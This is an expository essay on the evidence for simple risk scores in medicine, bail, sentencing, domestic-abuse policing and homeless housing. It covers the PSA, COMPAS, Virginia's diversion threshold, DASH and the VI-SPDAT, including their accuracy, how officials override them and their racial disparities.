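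Existing trials show modest and uneven effects. Rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions by about 14% across five sore throat trials. Five appendicitis trials together suggested that rules cut unnecessary operations by a third, but the result was also compatible with no reduction. A rule for neck injuries reduced scans without missing any injuries, but a rule for head injuries from the same Canadian research group did not reduce scans. Researchers often tested rules they had invented, as Little, Stiell and two of Poldervaart's colleagues did.

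A few trial reports also include an estimate of what would have happened if doctors had always followed the rule. A Swiss trial tested a score, based on three laboratory tests, for deciding which feverish children needed antibiotics. Doctors prescribed them to about 42% of children with or without the score, but strict use of the score would have reduced that to 31%. This calculation does not show that the lower rate would have been safe, because doctors may have had good reasons for overriding the score in some cases.

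Complex models face the same obstacles as simple rules. David Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017) randomized 142 patients in two Californian intensive care units. Staff had the hospital's existing sepsis alert for every patient, and for about half they also had an alert from a machine-learning model. Sixteen of 75 patients died with the existing alert alone, and 6 of 67 with both. The difference is large but based on 22 deaths, and some of the researchers worked for the company that made the model. Because the model's alert was added to the existing one, the trial does not show whether a complex model improves care when it replaces a simple rule.

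The largest body of trials concerns scores that estimate a healthy person's risk of a heart attack or stroke. A 2017 Cochrane review by Kunal Karmali and colleagues covered 41 trials and about 194,000 people. Doctors who received the scores prescribed more drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, and their patients' upper blood pressure fell by almost 3 points on average. But 5.4% of patients whose doctors had the scores suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 5.3% of the others. Those percentages come from only three trials, with about 99,000 people, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low quality. Longer trials might find a benefit, since the drugs take years to prevent many heart attacks.

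## Field evidence from courts, police and housing services

Officials get little feedback on their scores. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court, and a housing agency seldom hears what became of the people it turned away. By contrast, a doctor who overrides the HEART score learns within weeks whether the patient had a heart attack. Researchers therefore have to infer much of what the court and housing records leave out. Most of their studies find that officials' decisions shift slightly towards what the score recommends, with no clear benefit to the public.

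### Bail and the Public Safety Assessment

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until trial and on what conditions. More than 40 jurisdictions have given judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help with that decision. Court staff look up nine factors, which cover the person's age, current charge and criminal record, and add up points for each of three risks. The points below come from NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, a summary by an American association of defence lawyers.

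| Factor | Missing a court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged under 23 | | 2 | |
| Current charge is violent | | | 2 (3 if under 21) |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | | 1 | |
| Earlier felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
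| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | |
| Missed court date longer ago | 1 | | |
| Earlier sentence of 14 days or more behind bars | | 2 | |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A conversion table turns each of the first two totals into a level from 1 to 6. For the third risk, a total of 4 or more raises a "violence flag".

Suppose the police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting while another charge is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, missed one court date last year and has never been to jail. For the risk of missing court, he has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which is level 4. For the risk of a new arrest, he has 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, which is level 5. For the risk of violence, he has 2 points and no flag. If he had been 23, his level for a new arrest would have been 4.

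Each court system must first write its own table matching the levels to release conditions, and the judge can depart from it, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the organization that supports courts using the score. In its rules for users, APPR (2022) also forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand, because people make mistakes. This rule conflicts with the main appeal of the method, which is that it needs no computer. The method's simplicity still helps the defendant, since staff must list the result for each factor, and a lawyer can check the list against the record.

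### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). A clerk calculated the PSA for every case but printed it for the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout included a recommendation for either a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return) or cash bail, based on the scores and local policy.

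Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people at level 5 for a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58% when the judge did not. The share of people who committed a new offence before their case ended was 28% with the printout and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

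Danser and colleagues speculate about two explanations. The PSA may have predicted badly in Dane County, where people at high levels missed court only slightly more often than people at low levels. Or bail itself may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even at level 5, where the printout changed about 13 decisions in 100, it could have prevented roughly one offence per 150 cases. A better prediction model might fix the first problem, but it would help much less with the second, because an accurate forecast makes no difference for someone who would return to court under either kind of bail.

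Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from 1,891 cases to compare how often the judge and the score were wrong. A mistake meant either demanding cash from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond, or giving a signature bond to someone who would not. Nobody can observe the first kind directly. But because printouts were assigned to cases at random, the groups with and without them contained similar people, and the researchers could compare error rates without knowing either rate exactly.

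The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, and the error rate stayed the same. When the judge had the printout and disagreed with the recommendation, the judge was more lenient in 162 cases and harsher in 70. Always following the recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made on missed court dates and violent offences, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have missed court or offended. A large language model making the decisions alone also did worse than the judge.

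Whether a judge's decisions are better than a rule's recommendations depends on how bad each kind of error is. Imai and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were better unless an offence was considered much worse than a needlessly harsh decision. A county that takes that view could reasonably prefer the stricter recommendations, just as a hospital that is more worried about missed cases lowers its count threshold.

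The interim data also suggested unequal effects. With the printout, the share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. There were only 400 women, so the change may be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues found no comparable difference by race. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the early analysis covers a single judge. That judge handled cases with and without the printout, and what the judge learned in cases with it may have affected decisions in cases without it.

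### Kentucky and Mecklenburg County

Judges in Kentucky have had less freedom to ignore a score, because a 2011 law made them consider one in bail decisions. The law also required them to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money unless they gave a reason not to. The score was then based on 12 questions, and the PSA replaced it in 2013. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, examined more than a million Kentucky cases in a 2018 article. She found that judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and within a few years judges had drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial increased. After accounting for regional trends, she found no change in racial gaps in detention.

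Albright (2023) studied a period when Kentucky judges received a recommendation of leniency in some cases and none in others. For defendants on the margin, the recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more likely. Albright's explanation is that judges who followed the recommendation would face less blame if a defendant committed a crime after release. Judges also differed in how often they followed it, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. A complex model would not fix this, because the inequality came from how judges treated defendants with equal scores.

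The most favourable field evidence comes from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which replaced an older risk score with the PSA in 2014. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants, with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. The county changed several policies at the same time, so the score may explain only part of the result. Together with Kentucky's experience, though, the result suggests that a score has more effect when the court also changes its routines.

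Interviews and observation help explain why judges use scores so unevenly. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges cited scores selectively, often to justify a harsher decision that they found convenient for other reasons. For *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), Riley observed the staff who administer pretrial scores and concluded that the scores were unlikely to guarantee racial or economic equity, or fewer people in jail, in the long run.

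### Virginia's sentencing threshold

Virginia used a point score to free up prison beds. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To make room, it aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. Its sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a score for the risk of a new felony conviction within three years. Offenders get points for the type of offence, additional offences, age, sex, employment, marital status, recent arrests, earlier felony convictions and earlier imprisonment.

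The commission set the threshold so that a quarter of offenders would fall below it, originally at 35 points and from July 2004 at 38. It based the number on a target for prison beds and did not weigh missed offenders against needless imprisonment. When an eligible person scores below the threshold, the judge receives a cover sheet with the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked, meaning probation or a shorter stay in jail. The exact score is in the pages behind the cover sheet.

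Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of that box by comparing offenders just below the threshold with offenders just above it. Offenders one point apart are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the threshold probably comes from the box. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

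Most people would find a sharp cutoff hard to defend to the person with one point too many. The usual reply is that any rule has to draw a line somewhere. Even with a complex model, the commission would still have to choose the predicted risk at which to tick the box, and people on either side of that line would be almost identical. Making the consequences gradual is a more useful response. Florida's score sheet does this above its threshold, where the minimum sentence grows with every point. Virginia could have suggested a slightly shorter sentence for each point fewer instead of using a box.

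The box influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the offenders it recommended for diversion. A judge who sentences outside Virginia's guidelines has to explain why in writing, but the box only added diversion to the sentences that the guidelines allowed, so a judge could ignore it without giving a reason. About 30% of the offenders who appeared eligible had no score. *Judging Risk*, which analyses Virginia's sentencing data and a survey of its judges, also found that use of the score varied greatly and that judges were divided over it.

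Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the state introduced the score in 2002. Offenders with low scores served less time and those with high scores served more, leaving total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had shifted imprisonment from safer to riskier people.

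Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so the score gave them more points, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After courts adopted the score, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely than before to go to prison or jail, relative to older offenders, and their sentences grew 12% longer by the same comparison. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these figures would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation. Not all of these overrides were errors, because a sentence is partly a judgement of blame, which a prediction of future crime leaves out. A complex model trained on the same outcome would also treat youth as a sign of higher risk, and judges would presumably resist it for the same reason.

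Across the state, the score did not measurably widen the sentencing gap between Black and white offenders, though the data do not rule out a moderate increase. The gap did widen in the courts where judges paid most attention to the score. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with white offenders than with Black offenders who had the same high scores. In 2013 Virginia revised the score, dropping the questions about jobs and marriage. Stevenson and Doleac found no change afterwards in racial gaps, sentences or reoffending.

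Virginia's score for sex offenders had the opposite aim. Its three thresholds raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% and 300%. People just above a threshold got sentences 34% longer than people just below, yet average sentences for rape fell after Virginia introduced the score. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, which is close to Albright's explanation of bail decisions in Kentucky.

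Officials override complex models too, and doing so can protect people. On a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers see a risk score that a computer calculates from many county records. Where the system required a supervisor's approval to drop a case, workers tended slightly to defer to the score. But in most cases where the score was wrong, they overrode it correctly, and they noticed children in danger whose scores were too low. Officials are an advantage when they have facts that the score lacks and know when to use them. In courts, however, it is hard to tell such overrides from habit or prejudice.

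### Two facts against COMPAS

Comparisons on criminal records give little support to the idea that weak results in court come from point scores being too crude. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula used by many American courts, with much simpler methods on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, so predicting no new arrest for everybody would have been right about 55% of the time.

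| Method | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | up to 137 items | 65.4% |
| Support vector machine, a more flexible model | 7 facts | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression | 7 facts | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | age and number of earlier convictions | 66.8% |

Dressel and Farid also showed groups of 20 online workers short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants. The groups' majority votes were right 67% of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS on the same people.

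The company behind COMPAS replied that its recidivism score uses only six items, and that the rest concern a defendant's needs. That makes the comparison less damaging to COMPAS, but it supports the finding that a few facts carry nearly all the predictive information. The result for human predictions is less secure, because the workers learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges do not. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that people who got no such feedback did worse than the algorithms.

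COMPAS is also the best-known case of unequal errors. Among Broward defendants with no new arrest, it had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, and under a quarter of white ones. Dressel and Farid's two-fact model had a similar gap. Part of the cause is arithmetic, because any calibrated model produces such a gap when the groups differ enough in their rates of arrest. Suppose a score puts people in two levels, with a 60% and a 20% chance of a new arrest, and those chances are correct for everyone. If 60 people in a group of 100 are at the high level, 24 of them will have no new arrest, and neither will 32 of the 40 at the low level. The score therefore wrongly rates 24 of the 56 people with no new arrest as high risk, or 43%. In another group of 100 with only 30 at the high level, the error rate is 12 of 68, or 18%.

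The rates may also mislead. Police arrest people more often where they patrol more, so arrest records partly measure policing. A person from a heavily policed area gets more points for past arrests and is also more likely to be arrested again, which makes the score look accurate. This problem affects a complex model at least as much as a card, and can be harder to notice there. With a card, a court can see which item causes the harm and remove it.

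*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), by Caroline Wang and colleagues, compared models on records from Florida and Kentucky. Several interpretable models predicted as well as the complex ones and were more accurate than COMPAS or the PSA. Some of the interpretable models fit in a simple table, while others have parts that can be inspected but need a computer to run. The team included Cynthia Rudin, a co-inventor of RiskSLIM, so it had a stake in simple models. By contrast, *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022), by Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, used parole records from Georgia and found trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability, with no model best on all three.

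Wang and colleagues also concluded that models may predict better if developers build them separately for each place and keep them up to date. The PSA uses a single national set of points, which may be one reason it predicted poorly in Dane County. Still, local, updated models are unlikely to predict much better. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac built their own score under ideal conditions, and it explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Such a score can still sort people into groups with usefully different risks, but it will be wrong about many of them.

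### DASH and domestic abuse

Police officers in most of the United Kingdom ask victims of domestic abuse 27 questions from a checklist called DASH, which forces adopted from 2009. The questions cover, among other things, injuries, fear, threats to kill, strangling, weapons, stalking, pregnancy, recent separation, money problems and cruelty to pets. Each "yes" scores one point. A total of 14 or more commonly means high risk and leads to a meeting where police, health, housing and other agencies plan the victim's protection. High-risk victims also get a specialist adviser.

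Equal weights are hard to justify here. A woman whose partner has strangled her, threatened to kill her and used a weapon, and who has just left him, scores four points for those facts. Another can reach 14 with less dangerous answers. The rules allow for this. *Risk pathways and our position on DASH*, from SafeLives, the charity that helped to develop the checklist, explains that professional judgement or repeated incidents can also lead to a meeting, whatever the count. These other routes also reduce the temptation to shape the answers, because an officer worried about a victim with 12 ticks does not need to find two more. Police officers also decide for themselves whether to grade the risk as standard, medium or high, using the form only as a guide.

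Two studies found that the grades predicted poorly. Emily Turner, Juanjo Medina and Gavin Brown analysed the records of a large English police force in 2019. The officers' grades were little better than chance at identifying who would suffer or commit abuse again, and the individual questions were weak predictors at best. This suggests that changing the weights would not be enough to fix the checklist, since a weighted sum of weak and overlapping answers is still weak. The questions may miss reliable predictors, or victims may not feel able to answer truthfully with a police officer in the room and the abuser next door.

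In 2021 Jeffrey Grogger and colleagues compared officers' DASH grades with machine-learning predictions. The officers' predictions were less accurate than a rule that used only how common repeat violence was. Algorithms that used the 27 DASH answers did better than the officers if a missed case counted as worse than a false alarm. Algorithms that used two years of criminal records did better still, and adding the DASH answers helped very little. Grogger and colleagues proposed ranking emergency calls by criminal record first, and designing a more sensitive questionnaire to find the false alarms among the highest-ranked calls.

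This is among the clearest cases in which a complex model beat a count, but most of its advantage seems to come from the records. Nobody tested a short point score on the same criminal histories. The records also contain only what victims or neighbours reported, so the algorithm can rate a man as low risk because his partner has never dared to call the police. With DASH, the officer can at least ask about unreported abuse.

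Some criticism of DASH also overstates its case. Particle.news' *UK Safeguarding Minister Says DASH Domestic Abuse Risk Tool 'Doesn't Work'* cites London School of Economics research in which officers had graded nearly nine in ten cases of repeat violence as standard or medium risk. That figure means little without the share of all cases graded high risk. If officers grade one case in ten as high risk, random grading would also miss nine in ten cases of repeat violence, so the grades would be no better or worse than chance. Victims graded high risk also get help, which may prevent the violence that would have confirmed the grade. Killings, the outcome people fear most, are too rare for any method to predict well. The BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* gives a total of 108 for England and Wales in the year to March 2024, against hundreds of thousands of police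 reports.

The government has moved slowly. In 2025 Jess Phillips, the minister responsible, told the BBC that DASH had "obvious problems" and that she would use it until she had something that worked. Families of women killed after officers had not graded them as high risk were exploring legal action. The government had asked SafeLives that July to review how agencies assess risk, and the New Statesman (2025) objected that a charity should not judge a system built around its own checklist. The Home Office replied that the project was not a formal review of DASH. In a written answer that November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Gender Based Violence* (2025), Phillips acknowledged "challenges in the existing system" and promised to make it as effective as possible.

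Phillips has also argued that the form is only part of the problem. According to Today's Family Lawyer's *Dash assessment failures*, she believes that services now use the form to ration help after years of cuts, and that "just having a better tool will not improve outcomes on its own". This is a weaker defence of the checklist than it may appear, because a more accurate model could send existing advisers to the right people even though it would not create more of them.

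The women's charity Refuge (2025) uses DASH routinely and supports a government review. In Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks for domestic abuse* (2025), the criminologist Sarah Pemberton says that DASH does not reflect the lives of victims from ethnic minorities. If the questions omit the forms of abuse these victims suffer, they will get fewer ticks than other victims in the same danger. An algorithm trained on DASH answers would have the same fault.

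Some police forces have moved to a newer form, DARA, which records how often controlling behaviour happens rather than only whether it happens. SafeLives points out that DARA is for police only and does not cover some kinds of abuse, such as so-called honour-based abuse. An area that adopts it therefore still needs another form for its hospitals and charities.

### The VI-SPDAT and housing

American cities have far fewer subsidized homes than homeless people, and federal rules require them to use a standard assessment to decide who comes first. Many chose the VI-SPDAT, a survey that the consulting firm OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions released in 2013. OrgCode (2023) says it tested a second version in 2014 with advice from frontline staff and people who had been homeless. By 2015, more than a quarter of the country's roughly 400 regional homelessness networks reported using the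 survey, according to the USC Center for AI in Society (2023).

The single-adult form of the second version has a maximum score of 17. A person gets one point for each condition that applies, such as being 60 or older, having been homeless for a year, or having used emergency services at least four times in six months. Someone with physical illness, mental illness and addiction gets an extra point for the combination, an unusual attempt to include an interaction in a count.

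| Score | Next step |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | no housing programme |
| 4–7 | assessment for rapid re-housing, which pays rent for a limited time |
| 8–17 | assessment for permanent housing with support services |

One extra point, from 7 to 8, may change what a person gets from a few months' rent to a home for life. The score therefore needs to be reliable, but the evidence for that is poor. A 2018 study by Molly Brown and colleagues of 1,495 adults in a county in the American Midwest found that people who took the survey twice often got different scores. The scores also did not predict who would return to homeless services, although the type of housing people received did. If a quarter of interviews gave a score one point too low, a quarter of the people who should score 8 would miss the top band because of who interviewed them, or when.

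Timing matters because almost every answer comes from the interviewee. The questions cover drug use, mental illness, debts and sex work, which people may not want to discuss with a stranger. In San Diego, the Regional Task Force on Homelessness (2025) advises day centres to wait until 7 to 14 days after someone's first visit, when staff have gained the person's trust. Someone who hides an addiction out of shame loses a point. Scores can also be too high, because people who know how the scoring works can exaggerate and caseworkers who want to help can prompt answers that add points.

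The best evidence of such gaming comes from Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide who qualified for welfare. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that, after local officials learned how the formula worked, a suspiciously large number of families began to score just below the limit. A complex or secret model is harder to game, but it also keeps honest applicants from finding mistakes in their own scores. Checking answers against other records protects against gaming without making scores harder for applicants to check. The PSA is less prone to gaming than the VI-SPDAT partly because it uses court files.

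Racial disparities in scores were the main reason opinion turned against the survey. In 2019 Catriona Wilkey and colleagues at the consulting group C4 Innovations examined scores from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington, and found that people of colour scored lower on average than white people. Courtney Cronley found a similar gap between Black and white women in 2020. A lower score means a lower place in the queue, although Black Americans are much more likely to become homeless. In Los Angeles they are 9% of the population and 30% of homeless people.

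The racial gap in scores may arise partly because several questions measure contact with services as much as need. Someone who avoids hospitals, has never had a diagnosis or distrusts the interviewer will get fewer points than someone equally ill who has a doctor. Lower average scores do not prove bias, since white people who become homeless may on average be more ill. But nobody had an independent measure of need good enough to show that the gap reflected a real difference in need. A complex model fitted to the same answers would have reproduced the gap, and one fitted to later hospital visits could have favoured people with better access to hospitals.

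OrgCode reached a similar conclusion about its own survey, and in *The Time Seems Right* it called for a replacement designed around equity. It announced in December 2020 that it would phase the survey out, and the Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness' *Triage and Assessment Tools* gives the end of 2022 as the end date for support. OrgCode kept the full SPDAT, a longer assessment that caseworkers use to plan a person's support.

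No single tool replaced the VI-SPDAT. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) gives a history of the survey as part of a series on what should follow it. Researchers in Los Angeles worked with local agencies on a revised version. The housing network in Racine, Wisconsin, replaced three forms of the survey with a single survey of its own for all households, according to a Racine CoC staff guide. San Diego was still using the VI-SPDAT in January 2025. Bitfocus' *Forms & Manuals* page for Santa Clara County, California, lists versions for single adults, families and young people that date from June 2025, four and a half years after OrgCode announced the phase-out.
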